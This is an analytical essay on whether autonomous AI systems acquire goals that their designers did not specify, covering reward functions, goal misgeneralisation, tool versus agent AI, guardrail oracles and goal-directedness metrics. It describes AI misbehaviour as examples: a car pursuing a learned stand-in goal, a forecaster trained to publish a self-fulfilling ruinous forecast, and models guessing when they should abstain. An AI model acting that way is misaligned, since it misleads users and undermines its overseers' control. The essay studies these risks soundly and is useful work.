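# Whether acting autonomously under uncertainty implies goals that designers did not specify

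## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Philosophers of artificial intelligence and researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, disagree about where a machine's goals come from. According to one view, a program that only answers questions needs only knowledge, but a machine that acts in real time on incomplete information must have goals of its own, including some that its designers never gave it. If this view is right, it matters for safety, because engineers can check and correct a goal they wrote down far more easily than one they did not.

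A driverless car is travelling at 40 kilometres an hour towards a parked van that hides part of the pavement, and a child may be about to run out from behind it. The car covers eleven metres every second, so the software must act before it can find out, and holding speed is as much an act as braking. Suppose the software calculates a one in a thousand chance that a child is about to appear. Braking would remove the danger but cause a delay that counts as 1 unit of harm, while a collision counts as 5,000 units. Holding speed then has an expected harm of 5 units (5,000 × 1/1,000), so the car should brake. If a collision counts as only 500 units, the expected harm of holding speed falls to half a unit and the car should carry on. Two cars with the same probability estimate can therefore act differently because they weigh delay against injury differently.

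### Basic terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, for every history of observations. The car's policy might give "brake" for any history that includes a parked van and a ball rolling into the road. Engineers can write a policy by hand as a list of rules, but they now more often store it in a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values.

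A system has *incomplete information*, also called partial observability, when it cannot observe everything that affects the outcome of its actions. It can cope by keeping a *belief state*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world given what it has observed. Suppose a ball rolls out one time in five when a child is about to follow it, and one time in 5,000 otherwise. Seeing the ball then raises the probability of a child from one in a thousand to about one half. Even the car that counts a collision as 500 units now faces an expected loss of 250 units if it holds its speed, so both cars brake, and someone who watched only this incident would see no difference between them.

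*Training* is the repeated adjustment of a model's numerical values to improve a score. In supervised learning, the score measures how well the model's outputs match answers that people have supplied. Reinforcement learning doesn't use such answers. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe it as learning by trial and error from feedback. A robot arm can learn to grasp objects this way. A *reward function* expresses the feedback as a numerical score, which training or planning tries to raise. A designer might give the car one point for each kilometre travelled and subtract 5,000 for a collision. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive moments of a trip, training looks for a policy with a high expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where T is the last moment. An action that slightly lowers the reward now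 can therefore score well if it leads to higher rewards later.

The designer writes the reward function, and training produces the policy. After training, the car may drive for years without computing a reward again, so it would be a mistake to treat the designer's reward function as a description of something inside the car. A *utility function*, which is distinct from both, assigns numbers to outcomes such that an agent's choices maximise the expected value of those numbers.

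### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Acting under uncertainty requires weighing outcomes, which beliefs alone do not settle.
2. A system that weighs outcomes competently must contain a goal.
3. In trained systems designers do not write that goal. Training produces it.
4. What training produces can differ from what the designers intended.

Together the premises imply that a trained machine that acts competently under uncertainty contains a goal that nobody wrote, and that this goal may differ from the intended one. They do not show that it *must* differ, because premise 4 establishes only that it may. Premise 3 limits the conclusion to trained systems, so it does not cover a car whose engineers entered the figure of 5,000 themselves and programmed the software to calculate with it.

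The philosopher Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, reports Premise 2 as part of the predominant view among writers on the long-term risks of AI, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. On that view, a system without a well-defined goal would either do nothing or act more or less arbitrarily, and so would not count as a rational agent. These may not be the only two possibilities. A car that follows the hand-written rule "slow down beside every parked van" does something, and does not act arbitrarily, even though the reason for the rule may exist only in the minds of the people who wrote it. Whether Premise 2 holds depends largely on what it takes for a system to "contain" a goal, and researchers have proposed several competing tests.

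The support for premises 3 and 4 comes from experience with training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers intend. In their example, training rewards a language model for predicting the next word of a text, while the developers want a product that gives people accurate and helpful information. This shows a gap between what the developers want and the *training objective*, the score by which training selects among possible models. Premise 4 also requires a gap between the intended goal and whatever goal the finished model has, if it has one. Some researchers argue that training can produce a mesa-optimiser, a model that itself searches over options and scores them by an internal objective.

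A separate argument, the subgoal route, does not need premises 3 and 4. Any assigned goal leads to further goals, because achieving it usually requires intermediate steps. This is true even if an engineer specified the machine's goal in full, and regardless of whether training went wrong.

### Four meanings of "a goal the designers did not specify"

The conclusion of these arguments is ambiguous, since people use the phrase "a goal the designers did not specify" for at least four things.

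A goal that designers did not specify can mean an unwritten trade-off. Suppose engineers train a self-driving car to copy human drivers. Nobody states how much delay is worth a given reduction in risk, but an observer could work out a rate of exchange from enough cases of the car braking or not braking. The engineers chose the two things being traded, safety and speed, but not the rate.

A "goal" can mean a subgoal, which is pursued only because it helps to reach another goal. A self-driving car instructed to take a passenger to the airport may first drive to a charging station. If the passenger cancels the trip, that reason for charging disappears.

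A learned stand-in for the intended goal is more troubling. If every training trip ended at a taxi rank under a green sign, the car might learn to head for the sign instead of the rank. In a new city, it would then drive smoothly past the taxi rank and stop under the green sign of a pharmacy. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

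Finally, the phrase can mean a new final goal, which the system pursues for its own sake and which does not serve the assigned goal. Totschnig gives the example of an agent that decides by itself to devote its efforts to attaining knowledge or to justice. A car would have such a goal if its software gave up carrying passengers to pursue knowledge or justice instead.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a car driving off to charge itself is not evidence that it would ever abandon its passengers for the sake of knowledge. If premises 1 and 2 hold, they support the unwritten trade-off but little beyond it. Adding premises 3 and 4 allows for the learned stand-in. None of these premises implies a new final goal, meaning an end the system sets for itself, and the case for that rests on a different argument.

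### Two senses of autonomy

That argument depends on what "autonomous" means. In engineering, it means working without human guidance. Totschnig notes that assembly-line robots work reliably because people have carefully prepared their surroundings, whereas a driverless car has to cope with streets that nobody controls. The car's purpose, to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another, remains fixed. Philosophers generally use the word for the stronger capacity to set one's own ends, or in Kant's phrase to "give oneself the law". Totschnig calls this full autonomy. A machine can be highly autonomous in the engineering sense without being able to set its own ends, so showing that it has its own goals takes more evidence than the fact that it acts autonomously in that sense.

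Totschnig offers a further argument about machines with a general understanding of the world and of themselves. It opposes what Totschnig calls the finality argument, which holds that a rational agent will never change its final goal, because it judges every possible action by that goal and changing the goal would make it less likely to come about. People do change their ultimate aims, but defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution left people with a muddle of drives and no truly final goal to change. They also reject the objection that refusing ever to reconsider looks unintelligent, on the grounds that it judges machines by a human standard. Totschnig grants both replies some force and instead attacks the assumption that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world.

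The first part of Totschnig's objection concerns what a goal means. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paper clips and that converts the whole universe into them. Following the philosopher Steve Petersen, Totschnig asks whether an object still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. The machine's answer will depend on how it comes to understand the world. Specifying the goal in technical terms would not remove the problem, because those terms rest on scientific theories, which change. People today would not know what to do with a goal stated in terms of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

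Totschnig's second point is that a general AI would understand what goals are, and would know that a goal has authority only through some value it serves. It would therefore adopt only goals it found valid in light of values it recognised. Totschnig concludes that both the fear of a paper-clip machine and the hope of controlling a general AI by choosing its goal well are unfounded.

These two points support different conclusions. A machine that reinterprets "paper clip" still has the goal people gave it, at least in wording, and its behaviour looks more like a case of the learned stand-in than of a new final goal. Totschnig counts this as full autonomy "for all practical purposes". The point about validity would yield a new final goal, but it assumes that a machine will stop pursuing its goal because it judges that goal groundless. Anyone who accepts premise 1 should hesitate to assume this.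 If beliefs alone do not settle how to weigh outcomes, it is unclear why the belief that a goal is groundless should settle it. A Kantian would reply that responding to such judgements is part of being rational, which turns the dispute into one about rationality in general.

Totschnig claims only that full autonomy is possible in principle, and excludes the driverless car, which cannot learn about anything beyond road traffic. General-purpose models now cover many domains, which removes one of the limits Totschnig saw in the machines of 2020, though having broad knowledge is not the same as revising a final goal.

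Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, agrees that the finality argument fails, but for reasons closer to engineering. The argument assumes an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility and predicts the results perfectly. Real systems do neither. When time is short, a good enough action found quickly may be better than the best action found late, and under risk a system may prefer a safe, modest result to a gamble with a higher expected value. No model of the world is perfect either, since a perfect one would have to be as complex as the world. An agent might therefore take an action that changes its utility function without predicting the change. In Dennis's account, then, incomplete information can lead to new goals, but this can happen by accident, which is quite different from a machine setting its own laws. Dennis does think, however,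 that systems that do not simply maximise expected utility might sometimes change their utility functions deliberately.

Dennis also doubts that full autonomy requires a system to change its final goal. A system with the fixed goal of serving humanity might make paper clips until there are enough of them, then turn to something more useful. Many people would call it fully autonomous even though its highest goal never changes. Not every AI system has a highest goal, either. In the branch of AI known as planning, a goal is usually a state of affairs that the system either brings about or does not, such as *enough* paper clips. These systems have no widely agreed mechanism for adding new goals of their own. The ethicist Segerdahl (2022) later read Totschnig's paper and suspected that the whole discussion projects human self-images onto future machines, and wondered whether finding the right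 image to project is a sensible aim.

### "Explicit or implicit objectives" in European law

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some level of autonomy that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs (European Commission, *Article 3*). The law's preamble adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context (European Commission, *Recital 12*). Amendments in 2026 did not change the definition (consolidated text in Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*).

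In guidelines that do not bind the courts, the European Commission describes explicit objectives as those that developers encode directly, such as a cumulative reward to optimise. Implicit objectives are those that an observer may deduce from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and they may arise from training data or from interaction with the environment. That comes close to premise 3, but the legal term is looser than the argument needs. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definition of an AI system also contains the words "explicit or implicit objectives", gives two examples of implicit objectives. One is a self-driving system that obeys programmed traffic rules without "knowing" that their point is to protect lives. The other is a chatbot that acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback on its answers. Only the chatbot's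 objectives came from training, since protecting lives was the designers' own purpose, though it was never put into the software.

The law's notion of autonomy is also weak. According to the European Commission, a program that needs a person to supply every input still counts as autonomous if it generates the output itself. The Commission's examples of AI systems include an e-mail spam filter.

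## How acting differs from answering questions

A spam filter and a driverless car are both AI systems under European law, but only the car changes its surroundings with each output. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that people do not usually call a program an agent if it only recognises handwritten digits or predicts protein structures. On the view under test, such programs need only knowledge, but the car also needs a way to weigh outcomes, because it acts under uncertainty and beliefs alone do not settle how to weigh them (premise 1).

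### What changes when a system acts

An agent's outputs affect what it observes next, whereas a program that labels photographs gets the same next photograph whatever label it gave the last one. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) sets out the standard mathematical model, in which the world is always in some state that the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. A car that pulls out to pass the parked van gets a view of the pavement that it would not have had by staying behind, so its policy partly determines what evidence it gets.

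When a program acts, one mistake can also lead to others. A program that mislabels 1% of photographs will make one mistake per 100 photographs on average. Suppose a driving program has the same 1% chance of error at each step, but its first error puts the car in a situation it never encountered in training, and everything it does for the rest of the trip is wrong. Over 100 steps, it will make about 37 errors on average (the sum of 1 − 0.99^t for t from 1 to 100). This is a worst case, since a competent driver steers back, but steering back is a skill that labelling photographs doesn't require.

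Some errors cannot be undone. Being 95% confident that nobody needs a set of files may justify archiving them, because they can be restored, but not permanently deleting them. An agent also cannot always avoid harm by waiting. If a chatbot gives no answer, its user knows as much as before, but if a self-driving car's software gives no command at 40 km/h, the car travels about eleven metres in the next second.

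Deadlines limit how much a system can work out before it acts. Chai and Railton note that a driverless car must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents, with no time to consult a human controller. It also has no time for a complete calculation. Levine explains that updating probabilities exactly takes a great deal of computation, and that the number of possible futures to compare is exponentially large. At about 40 km/h, a car travels five and a half metres during half a second spent improving an estimate, so its design must set, explicitly or implicitly, how much distance a gain in accuracy is worth.

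### Why a probability does not settle an action

Suppose needless braking counts as a loss of 1, hitting a pedestrian as a loss of 1,000, and braking for a real pedestrian as no loss. If p is the probability that somebody is about to step out, the expected loss is 1,000p for holding speed and 1 − p for braking, so braking is better when p exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001. A pedestrian detector can output a probability of 0.002 without anybody having considered how bad a collision is. But the car needs a threshold to decide whether to brake at that probability, and any threshold amounts to a ratio between the losses from a collision and from needless braking.

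The losses assigned to each outcome also determine whether information is worth getting. With p at 0.002, the car's best choice on what it knows is to brake, at an expected loss of 0.998. If it could instead ease off a little and edge outwards, at a loss of 0.3, and find out for certain whether anybody is there, it would brake only for a real pedestrian, so looking would be worthwhile. With p at 0.0001, holding speed has an expected loss of only 0.1, so accepting a loss of 0.3 to look would be a waste. The tiger problem, a textbook puzzle in which an agent can accept a loss to listen at two doors before opening one, has the same structure. An agent that needs information can thus acquire the subgoal of getting it, but whether it needs any depends on both its losses and its beliefs.

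Premise 1 also holds for active inference, a theory from neuroscience that appears to do without this division between beliefs and costs. As Levine presents it, an agent has no utility function. It has a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive, and it chooses policies that make its future observations unsurprising by that standard. For instance, someone whose distribution is concentrated around a normal body temperature is surprised to feel chilled and reaches for a coat. In Levine's phrase, "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true". The theory changes the form of the goal but still needs something besides belief, because this distribution differs from the agent's forecast of what will happen. If the two were the same, the agent could avoid surprise by finding a dark, quiet room and staying there.

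The car does not have to store the figure of 1,000, however. An engineer could do the sum on paper and write only "brake above 0.001" into the code. A car that learns from recordings of human drivers copies the balance those drivers struck, including their bad habits. In reinforcement learning, the ratio comes from the penalties in the reward function. The ratio can also be an accident of training. If nearly all the recordings come from empty roads, the car may brake too rarely, whatever anyone thinks about how bad a collision is.

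Training can even cancel a trade-off that designers did write down. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) examines one such failure. Earlier researchers had trained a language model either to answer questions or to abstain, and had varied the penalty for mistakes according to a confidence target stated in the prompt, yet the model's behaviour hardly changed with the target. The paper traces this to a step in the training method that samples a group of answers to the same question and rescales their rewards by the spread within the group. If six out of eight answers abstain and score 0, and the other two are wrong, the rescaled values are about 0.58 for abstaining and −1.73 for being wrong, whether a wrong answer scores −1 or −9. Most groups contained only one or two different scores, so the size of the penalty had almost no direct effect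 on what the model learned.

### Trade-offs in answering

That failure involved a system that only answers questions, for which knowledge was supposed to be enough. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and abstaining earns 0. If a model has probability q of being right, answering earns q − k(1 − q) points on average, which is more than zero only if q exceeds k/(1 + k). The threshold is 50% if k is 1 and 90% if k is 9. If k is 0, the model should always guess, however unlikely it is to be right. This is the braking rule with answering in place of holding speed and abstaining in place of braking. If k is 1,000, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1/1,001.

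Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models keep making things up partly because most tests score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, argue similarly that rewarding only correctness during training can encourage guessing. They add a reward for stating a level of confidence that matches the chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues propose including in each question the confidence a model needs before it should answer. Without a stated threshold, they observe, no single model is best in general, except one that is always right.

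A model can have a confidence threshold for answering that nobody chose. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 multiple-choice questions in two rounds. In the first round the model had to pick an answer, and the researchers estimated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options. In the second round it could also abstain, and the researchers advised it in the prompt that it was better to be safe than sorry. It abstained on 57% of the questions, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. By the formula above, that threshold corresponds to treating a wrong answer as a little over three times as bad as a right one is good. The researchers urged caution but gave no figure, so this trade-off was unwritten. It was also loose, because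 the model shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose.

Kumaran and colleagues also altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose weights are public. When they added a pattern typical of high confidence, the model abstained on 7% of questions, and when they added the opposite pattern, it abstained on 66.5%. They attribute about two thirds of this effect to changes in the model's confidence and about a quarter to changes in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. Belief and threshold can therefore be distinguished in a language model, although a single intervention can change both.

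Leading models differ widely in how readily they guess. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with difficult factual questions, using a method described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It prompts every model to answer only if confident and deducts one point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, its guessing rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of partially or not at all. In October, this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, but 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In November, it was 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its newer GPT-6.2 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence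 Index*, 2026).

All the models received the same instruction, so the wording of the prompt cannot explain the gap. A model may guess often because its trade-off sets a low threshold for answering or because it overestimates what it knows, and the guessing rate alone does not separate these causes. Reasoning effort, which has no obvious connection with risk, can also shift the rate. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort, compared with the 11% at high effort.

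Which of these models is better depends on k, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 54. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which together with its guessing rate implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus is better if wrong answers do no harm (k = 0), the two models tie when k is a little over 0.5, and Carbon is better if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (k = 1).

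Designers can let the user choose how confident a model must be before it answers. After removing the faulty rescaling and adjusting the rewards, He and colleagues trained a single model to follow the confidence target given in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. But the user can see the trade-off and change it, which is hardly possible when the threshold is implicit in the trained weights.

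Premise 1 is true of both the driverless car and a chatbot that has to decide whether to answer, so it cannot be what separates acting from answering. A better candidate is whether a neutral option exists. An examiner can make silence neutral by scoring it zero, but no one can make doing nothing neutral for a moving car.

### Tool AI and agent AI

If answering also involves trade-offs, the case for building systems that only answer must rest on people staying in charge of what happens next. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. What Karnofsky called a *tool AI* calculates which action would most increase some quantity, then explains the result and the alternatives. An *agent AI* makes the same calculation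 and carries out the action. The two could be equally intelligent, since they differ only in the last step.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this arrangement would not last, because firms that wait for a person to approve every step will lose to firms that do not, especially in businesses such as high-speed trading. Branwen also argued that agents would become better at thinking, because a system that can choose which data to study, what to look up and how long to compute will learn more than one that takes whatever it receives. Chai and Railton likewise regard action as a primary way of learning. They cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and that, according to its developers, improved as they removed human input.

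AlphaZero supports only part of Branwen's case. It learned by acting inside a game, where losing harms nobody, and a program trained that way could still be used only to advise human players. The commercial argument has held up better. Levine notes that the first chatbots responded to a prompt and stopped, while their successors browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. By May 2026, AI systems could complete software tasks that take skilled people about sixteen hours, succeeding about half the time.

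An ordinary program can turn a language model into an agent by treating some of the model's text as commands. Suppose a user asks for a cheap train to Lyon on Friday. The model writes a search request. The program runs the search, adds the results to the text and passes it back to the model. The model then writes a request to open one of the offers, the program opens it, and the loop continues until the model writes that the job is done. The text so far is the history, the model is the policy, and the program carries out the actions. Developers usually train models further for such work, but the loop works without any change to the network.

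When a model acts rather than answers a question, a wrong guess about a date affects every later step, and buying a ticket may be impossible to undo. A willingness to guess that loses a point on a test can lose the user money when the model is buying tickets. The user still supplies the goal. Chai and Railton observe that people set most of the goals of current AI agents, and that the agents' freedom lies in forming subgoals and carrying out plans.

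### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has proposed keeping Karnofsky's distinction. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and several co-authors describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations without taking actions to imitate or please people. One component would generate theories to explain the data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would explicitly track uncertainty. The system could help human researchers and act as a guardrail for agents that other people build. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will do harm, and a simple rule would block the action if the estimate was too high.

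An earlier paper that Bengio co-wrote, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), works on the mathematics of such a guardrail. Because the correct theory of the world is unknown, the guardrail uses a cautious theory that the evidence still leaves plausible. Someone has to decide what counts as plausible and what probability of harm is too high. A limit of one in a billion might prevent a driverless car from driving at all, while a limit of one in ten would let it speed past schools. The Scientist AI can supply the probability but not the limit. This is more a merit than a flaw, because people can see the trade-off and argue about it.

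Branwen's objection is harder to answer. A guardrail slows an agent down and sometimes stops it, and a competitor can leave the guardrail out. The Scientist AI could also become part of an agent. Anyone with access could ask it which action is most likely to achieve some goal, have a program carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The goal would then be in the questions, and the system would not need one of its own.

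### Predictions that influence what they predict

Even without such a loop, a prediction can affect the world if people act on it. Suppose savers follow a published forecast of the probability that their bank will fail. If the forecast is low, they leave their money in the bank, and the probability is 5%. If it is high, they rush to withdraw, and the probability rises to 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would each be accurate if published, so no amount of knowledge about the bank determines which one to publish.

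The way developers score the forecaster may determine which forecast it publishes, with bad results. A common measure is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where failure counts as 1 and survival as 0. For an accurate forecast of probability p, the expected error on this measure is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the forecast of 5% and 0.0099 for the forecast of 99%. If training favoured whatever kept this error low, and accounted for the effects of the forecasts themselves, it would favour publishing 99% and ruining the bank, even though the developers had asked only for accuracy.

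Whether this happens depends on how the training works. Training only on old records doesn't reward a forecaster for causing a collapse, because its forecasts cannot change those records. The danger arises when developers keep training a system on outcomes its own forecasts have influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied that situation in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model stable if it best predicts the data that result from its own use, and they proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if, among other conditions, the data respond only weakly to the predictions. Panicking savers respond strongly, and both bank forecasts are stable.

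Armstrong and O'Rorke suggested a way around the problem in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Developers would score the system only when nobody reads its answer, so that it could not improve its score by influencing readers. Its answers would then predict what happens if nobody reads them. That is useful for a flood forecast, which people want so that they can move out of the way, but it does not tell the savers what will happen to their bank once newspapers publish a forecast about it.

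## What it means for a system to have a goal

Suppose training did lead a forecaster to publish the forecast that ruins the bank. An onlooker could have predicted this by assuming that the forecaster was trying to make its error small. An engineer who examined its weights might find only arithmetic that turns bank records into a percentage. They could agree about everything the forecaster does and still disagree about whether it has a goal. The same disagreement arises over premise 2, that a system which weighs outcomes competently must contain a goal.

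### Three accounts

On the *as-if account*, a system has a goal (an *as-if goal*) if an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it pursues that goal rationally, given its information, whatever happens inside it. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An opponent can trace the physical processes in its circuits, follow the instructions in its program, or ask what a rational player who wanted to win would do in that position. Dennett called the last method the intentional stance, and thought the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for the other two. He left open whether the computer really had desires, and considered taking the stance a practical choice, neither right nor wrong in itself.

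Ten years later, Dennett went further in *True Believers* (1981), arguing that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behaviour is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who could calculate every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares. If they failed to notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they would miss a real pattern. On this *pattern account*, a system really has a goal if and only if the goal belongs to the interpretation that best explains and predicts its behaviour as a whole.

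Philosophers call the general view interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss it as a way to credit language models with beliefs, desires and intentions. They emphasise that it allows very simple creatures to have such attitudes, and that it differs sharply from views that require consciousness or intelligence first.

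Under the more demanding *represented-goal account*, a system has a goal only if something inside it encodes the goal and the system uses that encoding to select its actions. A mission statement printed inside a robot's casing encodes a goal, but the robot doesn't use it to select actions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act when they ask whether language models have beliefs and desires.

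### Five test cases

The table applies the accounts to five cases. The candidate goals are keeping a bottle closed, keeping a room at 20°C, winning at chess (for both the search program and the lookup table) and posting a letter (for the person).

| Case | As-if account | Pattern account | Represented-goal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Barely | Barely | Yes, a minimal one |
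| Chess program with search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lookup table that plays identical moves | Yes | Depends on which situations count | No |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Probably, though perhaps not in one place |

Saying that a bottle cap wants to keep the lemonade in predicts nothing that an observer didn't already know. Dennett made the same point with the lectern in his lecture room. An observer could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and it would stay put. The desire adds nothing to the prediction, because the observer chose it to fit what the lectern was going to do anyway.

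The thermostat is a borderline case. Dennett was willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs and even fewer desires, but observed that the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it makes its goal about heat. If engineers added a camera that recognised shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, fewer and fewer interpretations of its goal would fit, until in practice only one remained. Oddly, the thermostat qualifies most easily under the represented-goal account, because its dial setting encodes a target temperature, which it compares with the reading to control the boiler. A represented goal can therefore be very simple, and here a person chose it.

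The accounts disagree most clearly about the two chess players. The program with search is a *planner*, which predicts the results of possible moves and scores them while it runs. The table is a *compiled policy*, which only stores the best reply to every position, worked out in advance. Nobody could build such a table for the whole of chess, but noughts and crosses is small enough. The blog post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares a search player and a table for that game, which make the same moves under the normal rules. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the search player still plays perfectly, while the table keeps making rows of three and loses.

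This test favours the search player, which adapts because somebody gives it the new winning condition. That amounts to replacing the part that encodes its goal, and the table has no such part. A larger table with a separate section for each set of rules would also pass. On the pattern account, the verdict on the table therefore depends on how many unusual situations count as part of "its behaviour as a whole". On the represented-goal account, a table of any size lacks a goal, because the goal guided whoever filled in the table but isn't encoded in it.

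People are a difficult case for the represented-goal account. The same post calls many humans goal-directed although no goal is "baked into the brain" for choosing actions. Dennett warned against picturing desires as sentences stored in the head. A customer who orders baked beans, for example, has no desire for a particular number of beans. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) cites research on mice whose brain activity tracked progress through a task, apparently without any need to represent the goal explicitly. Anyone who holds the represented-goal account and also thinks that mice and people have goals must accept that goals can be encoded indirectly or spread out, and such encodings are difficult to find in a machine too.

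### What premise 2 means on each account

On the as-if account, premise 2 is close to true by definition. If a system reliably does well by some standard, assuming that it aims at that standard usually helps predict what it will do. But the system doesn't literally contain the goal. The conclusion that a trained machine contains a goal nobody wrote then means only that the most useful way to describe the machine is as having such a goal. That can still matter a lot to anyone who needs to know what the machine will do next.

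The pattern account gives premise 2 more substance, because it implies that a machine that weighs outcomes competently across a wide range of situations really has a goal. Engineers may not, however, be able to find that goal in a particular place and correct it.

On the represented-goal account, premise 2 is false as it stands, and the lookup table is a counterexample. A defender may reply that the table weighs nothing because somebody did the weighing beforehand. But then the table acts without weighing outcomes, and premise 1 no longer covers it. The same is true of a car with only "brake above 0.001" in its code. "Weigh" must mean the same thing in both premises, so it cannot include a fixed threshold in premise 1 but only a calculation made at the time in premise 2. To show that a competent machine must have a represented goal, the argument needs a further reason why the machine could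 not work like the table.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random. Since a system can pursue a goal clumsily, they consider every level of success it could reach. For each level they take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible, and they keep whichever of these policies predicts the system best. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

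MEG_U(π) = max_m E_π [ Σ_D ( log m(D | o_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and E_π is the average over the system's own behaviour. D ranges over the system's decisions, and m ranges over the policies just described. For each decision D, o_D is what the system observes beforehand and n_D is the number of options it has.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese with 80% probability, so the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. For random guessing, the average is log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse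 that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident.

A low score on such a measure can come from poor ability, however. A mouse with a weak sense of smell may be doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

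GD = (E[actual result] − E[random result]) / (E[result with full use of abilities] − E[random result])

In one task, language models had to build the tallest tower they could from two simulated blocks, chosen from three to five. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the models could measure each one as often as they liked, with an error of about 10% each time. The researchers separately tested how accurately each model measured a block when that was its only task, then used the errors to simulate the towers it should be able to build. If random towers average 15 cm, a model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

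Most of the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 scored below the full mark of 1 on some tasks. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on four different tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait. Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

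The formula covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be trading accuracy against effort at a rate nobody specified. A low score can thus reflect either weak pursuit of the assigned goal or such a trade-off between that goal and something else.

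### Inferring a goal from behaviour

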